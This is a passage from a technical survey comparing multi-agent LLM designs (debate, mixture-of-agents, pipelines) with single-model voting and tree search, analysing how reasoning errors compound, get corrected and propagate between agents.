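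This is limited support for the prediction. The largest reversal, 2.5 points, is about 29 questions out of 1,175 and comes from the most favourable of 12 comparisons. The program also damaged only the model's own reasoning and left the question intact, so the experiment doesn't test long or cluttered source documents. The sequential design protects against this damage because each worker writes its result after the damage, and the next worker reads that result undamaged. A single agent that wrote down its intermediate results the same way might be just as robust.

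### Mixture-of-agents

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reach a more favourable conclusion about teams. The best method in their tests was mixture-of-agents, which works in layers:

1. In the first layer, several proposers answer the question independently.
2. In each middle layer, every proposer reads all the answers from the previous layer, with their reasoning, and writes a new answer that combines them.
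3. In the last layer, a single aggregator reads the latest answers and writes the final one.

In the orange problem, an aggregator that reads the solutions can return $6 even if most proposers forgot the $20 change. Unlike agents in a debate, the proposers don't keep earlier rounds in context, so extra layers don't make the prompts longer. With only two layers, the method is self-consistency, except that a model that reads the reasoning replaces the vote.

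Wunderlich and colleagues tested 34 configurations on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, using Llama 3.1 70B for every role and up to about 20 times the compute of one chain. The table shows the best result for each method.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One chain | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 chains | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4 |

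Debate leads self-consistency by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents leads it by 2.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, although the leads are somewhat more certain than that because all the methods answered the same questions. But debate and mixture-of-agents had many more configurations than self-consistency, which gave them more chances of a lucky high score. Mixture-of-agents also did well on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and with the 8B version of Llama, so its MMLU-Pro result is probably not just luck.

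Wunderlich and colleagues measure compute by estimated running time, which favours methods that read a lot. They base the estimate on the arithmetic a model performs and the time it takes to load its weights from memory. With their hardware and settings, writing a token takes about 0.18 milliseconds and reading one takes about 0.014, so reading is more than 12 times faster. The mixture with five proposers and four layers writes 16 responses and reads 55. If all responses are equally long, it uses about as much compute as 20 chains by running time, but as much as 71 by a plain token count, the measure that Wang and colleagues prefer.

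The results for smaller mixtures don't depend on this choice. Three proposers and one aggregator write four responses and read three, seven by a plain count, and they scored 70.1%, compared with 68.7% for self-consistency with ten chains. This is the best evidence here that a team can beat a vote at equal compute, though the difference is only 14 questions. For budgets of up to three chains, Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency.

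The quality of the proposers mattered much more than that of the aggregator. The largest mixture scored 69.6% with 70B proposers and an 8B aggregator, but only 52.9% with 8B proposers and a 70B aggregator. The lower score was more than 11 points below that of the same 70B model answering alone. Reading 15 weak responses, or summaries of them, evidently made the stronger model's answers worse.

### How far the studies conflict

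| Study | Budget | Single-model baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 calls or 10,000 tokens | Self-consistency | Vote level with or ahead of debate |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 6 calls per debate | One chain; self-consistency | Debate usually level or behind |
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | One chain | Single agent usually level or ahead |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time | Self-consistency | Debate and mixture-of-agents ahead |

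Tran and Kiela's results conflict less with those of Wunderlich and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Tran and Kiela used models that reason at length, so one chain can make use of a larger budget, at least up to one or two thousand tokens. Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model and produces a fairly short chain, so extra compute has to go into more calls. Tran and Kiela also did not test mixture-of-agents. The workers in their closest design, the ensemble, are instructed to return only a final answer, so the judge has no reasoning to check.

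The studies disagree more directly about debate and voting. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on MMLU-Pro and found that self-consistency scored 3.5 points higher than Du and colleagues' debate method. Wunderlich and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on the same benchmark and found debate 1.3 points ahead. They told their debaters to think step by step and picked the best of many configurations, which may account for much of the difference.

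None of the four studies compared a team of agents using a reasoning model with a majority vote among independent chains from the same model at equal budget. Tran and Kiela's budgets had room for such a vote, since Qwen used only 1,307 of the 10,000 tokens allowed on FRAMES and seven chains of that length would have fitted.

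## How errors build up between reasoning steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.8, ten steps succeed only 11% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s:

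n = ln s / ln p.

A chain has an even chance of success (s = 0.5) when n is about 3 steps at p = 0.8, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that steps are equally reliable and independent, so a mistake does not make later mistakes more likely. It also assumes that nothing repairs a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states this second assumption as the condition that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. Neither assumption holds exactly, and equal reliability is doubtful because about 60% of the chains in Game of 24 had already failed after the first equation.

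### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors at different steps are independent, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

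To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Many models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so a long context lowers accuracy by itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that added length lowers accuracy even when the extra text is blank space. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the length problem but not self-conditioning.

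Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may explain this, but so may the program's removal of earlier turns' reasoning from the context, since removing earlier turns also helped models without reasoning. Reasoning also made single turns far more reliable. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers in one turn with 80% accuracy. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176, which implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step.

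*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a similar dependence between steps in reasoning traces. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The higher rate does not affect the chance of a flawless chain, because it applies only after a mistake. If the rate after correct steps stays at 3.1%, a fifty-step chain has a 21% chance of being flawless. The higher rate matters when mistakes can be repaired, because a chain with one mistake soon has more to repair.

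Results from longer agent tasks are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs with ten models and concludes that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones in a row, the model should have completed 0.758⁴ = 33% of the long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. The average over all ten models, however, fell less than the same calculation predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%. (The prediction is somewhat higher if it is calculated for each model and then averaged.) DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each completed at least 79% of the longest tasks.

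Longer tasks may also be harder from the start, before mistakes in one subtask can affect the next. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short runs before completing the first subtask, compared with 25% of the longest runs.

### How often models repair a mistake

If a model repairs each wrong step with probability r before later steps use it, the probability that a step is correct rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. At p = 0.8, repairing half of the wrong steps raises the success rate over ten steps from 11% to 35%.

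*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) tested error repair by inserting a wrong number into a solution. Accuracy fell by 59.9% when the error was in the second step, 60.5% in the third and 61.7% in the fourth. The paper argues that models repair early errors more often than late ones, but these small differences are weak support for that claim. Reasoning models lost far less accuracy in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), where a wrong first step lowered it by 3.7% to 11.4% for most open models and not at all for Qwen3-235B. The two tests used different problems, so their results can be compared only roughly. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) also finds that models vary widely when given planted mathematical errors, with some correcting them and others continuing despite the contradiction.

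A model may leave an error in place even though it has the knowledge to correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer began with the same claim, it simply ended there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

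Over 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so the models recovered from an error in their own text roughly a third as often as from one in text they were given. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words like "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two sets of reasoning data contain 30 and 170 such words.

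These results suggest that giving a solution to a separate critic could help, because the critic would read it as someone else's work. However, planted errors are easier to correct than natural ones. When Tsui attributed to the user mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Self-correction can also do harm. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) estimated a small reasoning model's chance of success before and after each correction, using only solutions that ended in the right answer. Most corrections hardly changed the chance, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

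Stronger models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% base accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with 94% base accuracy, corrected 16.7%. This is likely because a strong model's few remaining errors are the hard ones.

Models' stated confidence does little to help find the errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations did much better. Given one correct and one wrong trace, it would score the correct one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that read only the text. Yuan and colleagues could not use this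 signal to repair the reasoning, but a search program might use it to reject branches.

### What an evaluator adds

Now suppose the model proposes several candidates for each step. An evaluator passes a right candidate with probability a and a wrong one with probability c, and the program picks at random among those that pass. Of all candidates, a fraction pa are right and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)c are wrong and pass. The chosen step is therefore right with probability

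pa / (pa + (1 − p)c).

If a proposed step is right with probability p = 0.8, and the evaluator accepts right steps with probability a = 0.9 and wrong steps with probability c = 0.3, then an accepted step is right with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or 92%. Ten steps then succeed 45% of the time, provided that some candidate passes at every step. The evaluator multiplies the odds that a step is right by a/c, which here raises them from 4:1 to 12:1. If a = c, the evaluator doesn't improve the odds.

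The formula does not include the number of candidates, because a step that passes is equally likely to be right no matter how many others pass. Extra candidates only make it more likely that at least one passes. The table assumes the program stops without an answer if no candidate passes.

| Candidates per step | Chance that none passes | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 4% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 40% |
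| 5 | 0.05% | 45% |
| No limit | 0% | 45% |

Going beyond 45% requires a better proposer or a better evaluator. Lowering c from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the success rate to 76%, while increasing a from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 49%. When there are many candidates, rejecting more wrong steps (lower c) helps more than keeping more right ones (higher a). MASTER's results fit this pattern, because it lost far more accuracy without its fact check than without its branches.

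The same limit applies to finished answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that generate programs until one passes a set of unit tests. Incomplete tests pass some wrong programs, and more attempts do not change the chance that a passing program is wrong. When they penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

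Checking every step works better than checking only the finished chain if the evaluator is equally reliable at both. In the example, a finished chain of ten steps is right 11% of the time. Checking only finished chains, with the same a and c, raises this to 27%, while checking each step raises it to 45%. But if the evaluator passed 51% of wrong steps instead of 30%, checking each step would also reach only 27%, so an evaluator that much worse at judging unfinished work would remove the whole advantage of tree search.

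### Pruned branches and persuasive mistakes

Most evaluators score the candidates, and the search keeps those with the highest scores. The search can prune a correct branch, as when GPT-4 rejected correct crossword words it did not recognise, or keep a wrong branch that looks persuasive. Generating more candidates helps when a correct one is pruned, because another correct candidate may score better, but it also makes persuasive mistakes more likely to appear, as in best-of-N.

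Suppose 5% of candidates are right, 1% are wrong but score higher than any right one, and the rest score lower. The top candidate is right if the N candidates include a right one and no persuasive wrong one, which has probability

0.99ᴺ − 0.94ᴺ.

Keeping only the best candidate would preserve a right step 22% of the time with 5 candidates and 58% with 30, but only 36% with 100. Keeping the best two would raise the figure for 100 candidates to 73%, because it would take two persuasive mistakes to push out every right candidate.

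*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a more general case, in which the score is the true value of a partial solution plus a bias and random noise. It shows that a wider beam reduces but does not eliminate the risk of losing every correct branch, and that this risk accumulates over the depth of the tree, much as in the pⁿ formula. The paper proposes keeping high-scoring partial solutions that also differ from one another, because similar ones tend to share the evaluator's errors. This method improved on ordinary search with a step scorer by 17% to 35% on average.

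*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that beam search can lose its advantage over repeated sampling as it gets wider. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, and a problem counted as solved if any finished solution was right. On GSM8K, beam search with a step scorer led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. With 16 solutions each, it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On harder competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions.

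The paper also examined failed searches guided by a scorer that estimates the chance of eventual success. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the model had at some step produced partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, but the search dropped all of them. The comparison favours repeated sampling in one respect, because it measures coverage rather than the accuracy of a selected answer. But the search probably used many more tokens than repeated sampling, because it generated eight candidates per step for every one it kept.

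### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to outperform best-of-N. A 13-billion-parameter model, CodeLlama, wrote database queries and short Python programs, and a simulated evaluator scored them using the correct answers. Chen and colleagues lowered the evaluator's accuracy by reversing a chosen share of its scores. Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate and overtook it at about 90%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. Even with a perfect evaluator, its lead over best-of-N was statistically significant on only one of three test sets.

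An evaluator with 80% accuracy is still useful. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the formula gives a 55% success rate over ten steps, compared with 11% for an unchecked chain. The 90% threshold is higher because best-of-N uses the same evaluator, but only on complete programs. That threshold also depends on the model and the task, so it is not a universal requirement.

The real evaluators in this study were mostly less than 90% accurate. When shown a correct and an incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on both sets of database queries and 94% of the time on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 did so between 64% and 72% of the time. Running the programs and adding the results to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 90% on the queries and 77% on GSM8K. Even with this improved evaluator, tree search solved 66.0% of one query set, compared with 67.0% for best-of-N.

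With the strongest evaluator, tree search failed on 28 queries in that set that best-of-N answered correctly. In 17 of them, the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search rarely explored anything else. In the other 11, the search ended before it found a correct program.

A later paper, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 23 sets of mathematics problems and used a scorer trained to judge individual steps.

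| Method | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored on the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4 |
| MCTS | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 |
| Any of 8 right, using the answer key | 79.8 |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated many more tokens. A step's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scorer was therefore least reliable early on, when pruning a branch discards the largest number of possible solutions. It was also less reliable on kinds of problems missing from its training data.

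Scores also vary at random, so a search may leave a good branch unfinished because of how a step is phrased. When Wang and colleagues scored ten correct solutions to each GSM8K problem, the scores varied widely, most of all on hard problems. They also trained steadier scorers, and averaging these raised the accuracy of MCTS on MATH-500 by two percentage points, or ten problems.

### Voting on every step

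A program can also reduce errors without an evaluator by repeating each step and taking a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A single chain with 99.9% accuracy per move would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

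The system, called MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The prompt omits the rest of the move history, so a long history can't interfere with the model's output.

For each move, the program samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and all the wrong samples agree on one alternative, the right answer wins with probability

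pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The vote raises the odds of a correct step to the power k. In the ten-step example with p = 0.8, a lead of three votes turns odds of 4 to 1 into 64 to 1. Each step is then right 98.5% of the time and all ten are right 86% of the time, with an average of 4.8 calls per step.

For a million steps at 99.9% accuracy, k = 2 gives odds of about a million to one that a given step is correct, and a 35% chance of a flawless run. With k = 3, the odds rise to about a billion to one, and the chance of a flawless run rises to 99.9%. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s.

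This works only if the program votes often enough. If one call makes m moves, two samples agree only when all m moves match, and the compute required grows exponentially with m. Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from a majority vote on the result of many steps at once.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a model without reasoning training, with k = 3. The program discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted. Long answers were right about 90% of the time, but discarding the flagged answers helped mainly by reducing the number of moves with repeated errors. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using more than three million calls.

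One move needed 18 votes because the model kept making similar mistakes. In some samples, it read a peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. If such a mistake had been more common than the right answer, the vote would have selected it.

The method also depended on knowing the steps in advance. The strategy in the prompt determined every move: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. Each step had exactly one right answer, so any two right answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure each model's accuracy on sample moves before choosing a model and a value of k. A competition math problem has none of these advantages. Finding the next step is much of the difficulty, and two right steps may look completely different.

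In a preliminary extension, the model also had to split the problem into parts, and agents voted on both the proposed splits and the answers. With enough votes, this system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones.

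## How errors pass from one agent to another

A single model that makes a mistake halfway through a chain still has the question in its context, so a later step can correct the mistake. An agent in a team sees only what the program copies into its prompt. This restriction can keep a mistake from spreading, because agents that never read it can't build on it, but it can also deprive an agent of a fact it would need to notice that something is wrong.

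### Four routes through one pipeline

Suppose three agents solve the orange problem in sequence. A reader extracts the facts from the question, a solver works out the price of an orange from the reader's message, and a checker reviews the solution. The answer should be $6, but an error can reach it by four routes:

1. The solver takes a wrong message as fact. The reader writes that the buyer spent $50, and the solver correctly calculates 50 − 18 = 32 and 32 ÷ 2 = 16.
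2. The whole team works from the same false input. If someone typed the question with $10 in change instead of $20, every agent will agree on $11.
3. A summary loses information. The reader writes that an apple costs $3 and the buyer paid $50, which is true but leaves out the change. The solver again answers $16.
4. Nobody makes the necessary check. The checker's instructions are to review the arithmetic, which is correct, and the solver relies on the reader for the facts. No agent compares the reader's message with the question.

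The wrong message and the incomplete summary both lead to $16, so the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. Giving the solver the original question could fix either error. The data-processing argument for single agents applies exactly to the loss in the summary, because this solver never sees the question. Discussion can't fix the mistyped question, because the correct figure appears nowhere in the system.

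In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues classified real failures of agent teams in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks and has 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines the three groups of modes. System design issues include agents breaking their task or role instructions and systems lacking a rule for stopping. Inter-agent misalignment includes agents drifting from the task or ignoring one another's messages. Task verification covers missing and incorrect checks. Under MAST, the reader's omission would count as information withholding and the checker's as incomplete verification, but there is no separate mode for a mistyped question.

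*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which the later agents in a probability-estimation pipeline settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. In another case, peer critique eliminated a correct minority view, much like the conformity seen in debate experiments.

How common each failure is depends on the system. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 42% of failures to specification, 37% to misalignment and 21% to verification, but these figures come from an early version of MAST with just over 200 runs. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on messages, notes that the percentages have changed between revisions. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents, incorrect verification made up 9.1% of failures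 and information withholding only 0.8%. Some failure modes also require a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that agents with separate contexts have no shared conversation history to lose, though a lead agent can still delegate work and then fail to use the result.

### When a team gains and when it loses

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest controlled comparison of team structures covered here. Their December 2025 paper, which they revised in 2026, reports 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six test sets. All six require an agent to use tools and respond to what it finds. The five architectures were:

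- a single agent;
- independent agents, in which three agents work separately and the program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote;
- a centralized team, in which an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and reviews the results over up to five rounds;
- a decentralized team, in which three agents debate for three rounds;
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator and also lets agents message one another.

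The table gives the single agent's success rate in percent, then each team's change relative to it. A dash marks a value that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Test set | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – |
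| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% | – | – |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

These are relative changes, so the +80.8% on Finance-Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the −70.0% on PlanCraft is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change over all the teams and test sets was −0.3%. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

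The recorded runs suggest why finance and crafting differ so much. In one finance task, separate agents could study the news, the company filings and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the item. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and each handoff added a chance of error.

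Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 58% for independent agents, 263% for decentralized teams, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrid teams. They sometimes describe this as extra tokens, but the percentages match the increase in turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task and a hybrid team took 44.3, which is 515% more.

They also state that every system had the same reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per task. If so, the single agent averaged about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110, which leaves little room for working through a plan. However, total use appears to have been unequal, judging from their efficiency figures. The single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralized team, even though both solved about 46% of tasks, so the centralized team must have used about three times as many of the tokens counted in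 that measure.

From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a rule that using a team stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They call it their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. After a correction for having only six test sets, the coefficient that tests whether extra agents help less on tasks where single agents do better is not significant (p = 0.105). The coefficient that remains significant (p = 0.004) shows that systems do better on those tasks. WorkBench is also an exception to the rule, because decentralized teams gained slightly there even though the single agent already solved 62.9% of tasks.

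Kim and colleagues' full formula picked the best architecture for 87% of configurations held out from the original experiments. It did less well on three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus. For each one, it wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best. The models still gained from their best team. GPT-5.2 went from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. These gains look somewhat larger than a user should expect, because the best of four teams was chosen after seeing the results.

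### The 17.2-fold error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, decentralized teams 7.8-fold, hybrid teams 5.1-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. They estimated these figures from the tokens in the records of each run. They define the measure as the extra work that arises from coordination failures between agents, a definition that fits independent agents poorly because those agents exchange no messages. They attribute the independent agents' high score to the lack of any check, which lets each agent's mistakes go straight into the combined output.

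The number does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The task-level measure is the ratio of the two failure rates. Independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so it is

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18.

Single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.87. Kim and colleagues give the general range as about 1.1 to 1.3, but the success rates in the same paper put centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams at 0.98 to 1.03, essentially level with a single agent. (The 37.0% and 46.6% match averages over the four test sets other than SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Over all six, the ratio for independent agents is about 1.14.)

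Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict success by itself (p = 0.658). It had a significant effect only in combination with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022), and the estimated harm was greater where a single agent already does well. The test has limited power to separate causes because Kim and colleagues assigned each architecture one value for amplification, one for overhead and one for message density, and used those values for every model and task.

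The paper's breakdown by type of error is more useful for design. The table shows how often each type occurred, in percent. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting an earlier statement | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 | – |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
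| Leaving out established information | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | – |
| Misunderstanding between agents | – | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 |

An orchestrator that reads every agent's results caught missing information and contradictions better than wrong numbers. Hybrid teams added many misunderstandings. The centralized team made fewer errors of these kinds but was not more successful overall, because it gained 28.2 points on Finance-Agent and lost 28.6 on PlanCraft.

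### Predicting how far an error will travel

Kim and colleagues compared whole architectures. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure how strongly each agent passes on an error, and use this to predict the effect on the final answer. Their method, called REPA, has four steps:

1. Run the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted into the input of one or more agents.
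2. Have a separate model compare the two runs and score how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat this over a set of questions, and estimate how much of a change each agent passes on.
4. For a new question, measure the change where the error enters. Multiply the estimates along each path from there to the final answer, then add up the paths.

Suppose a false statement changes the reader's message by 0.8, and the solver passes on 0.5 of any change in that message. The checker reads the output of both earlier agents and writes the final answer. It passes on 0.9 of a change in the solver's work and 0.2 of a change in the reader's message. With these invented numbers, the path through the solver contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the change in the final answer, and the direct path from the reader contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total of 0.52.

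If the false statement also goes directly to the solver and the checker, and changes their outputs by a further 0.3 and 0.1, the total rises to 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.89.

By the same arithmetic, if only the reader gets the false statement, making the solver more careful would help more than hiding the reader's message from the checker. A solver that passes on 0.1 instead of 0.5 lowers the total from 0.52 to 0.23, while hiding the message lowers it only to 0.36. These totals measure how much the content changes, not the probability of a wrong answer.

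The full method scores four kinds of change separately: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Each gain is therefore a small matrix, because a factual error in an agent's input may lead to invented content in its output. For a path from agent 0 to agent k, the contribution is

MₖAₖ · … · M₁A₁ · M₀B · z.

Here z is the measured change at the source, and B describes how it enters the first agent's input. Each A describes how a message changes the next agent's input, and each M describes how an agent's output responds to its input.

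Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models in six kinds of team on HotpotQA. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared input got the false version, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent did. The first drop was larger partly because more agents read false text, but a shared error also removes the independence that makes votes and second opinions useful.

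The largest model had the highest accuracy in every team when the input was correct, but a shared error still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points, so a more capable model was not necessarily safer. The loss also depended on the team's structure. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a densely connected team, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

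REPA predicted which conditions would spread errors most. The rank correlation between predicted and measured propagation averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the paths between agents. It was much less successful at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25 for the regression. The comparisons were also not fully blind, because the model that scored the changes received information about the inserted errors, though it was instructed not to use it as evidence.

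Yu and colleagues then used the estimates to choose one agent that should receive retrieved documents. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens. Compared with giving the documents to every agent, it used 55% to 60% as many tokens, and accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another and clearly lower with the third. These token counts exclude the paired runs needed to estimate the gains. Those runs would be worthwhile only for a team that handles many similar questions.

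In a separate test, Yu and colleagues disabled agents by replacing their instructions, which reduced accuracy from 32% to about 17%. Restoring one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to about 31%. However, a disabled agent returned only a placeholder, which is far easier to trace than a plausible mistake.

### When later agents rewrite earlier answers

Errors can also shrink as they move along a pipeline. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten subjects, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new one. The study split the answers into claims and scored how poorly reference facts and a judging model supported them. In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

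Factual accuracy fell too, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents also removed or damaged correct material. Following individual claims from one agent to the next shows how:

| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions, % |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2 |
| Error kept | 21.3 |
| Error weakened | 19.4 |
| Claim deleted | 11.4 |
| Error amplified | 7.3 |
| Correct claim damaged or removed | 3.8 |
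| Meaning changed | 1.6 |

A claim that an agent deletes can't count as a hallucination, so a shorter or vaguer answer can score better without being more informative. Giving a model retrieved documents produced a higher hallucination score (0.352) than the three-agent chain, but also higher factual accuracy (0.815).

The main results do not separate an agent's position from the model that filled it. Each model's average score is identical to the average for one position, which indicates that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The improvement at the end may therefore come partly from switching to Llama.

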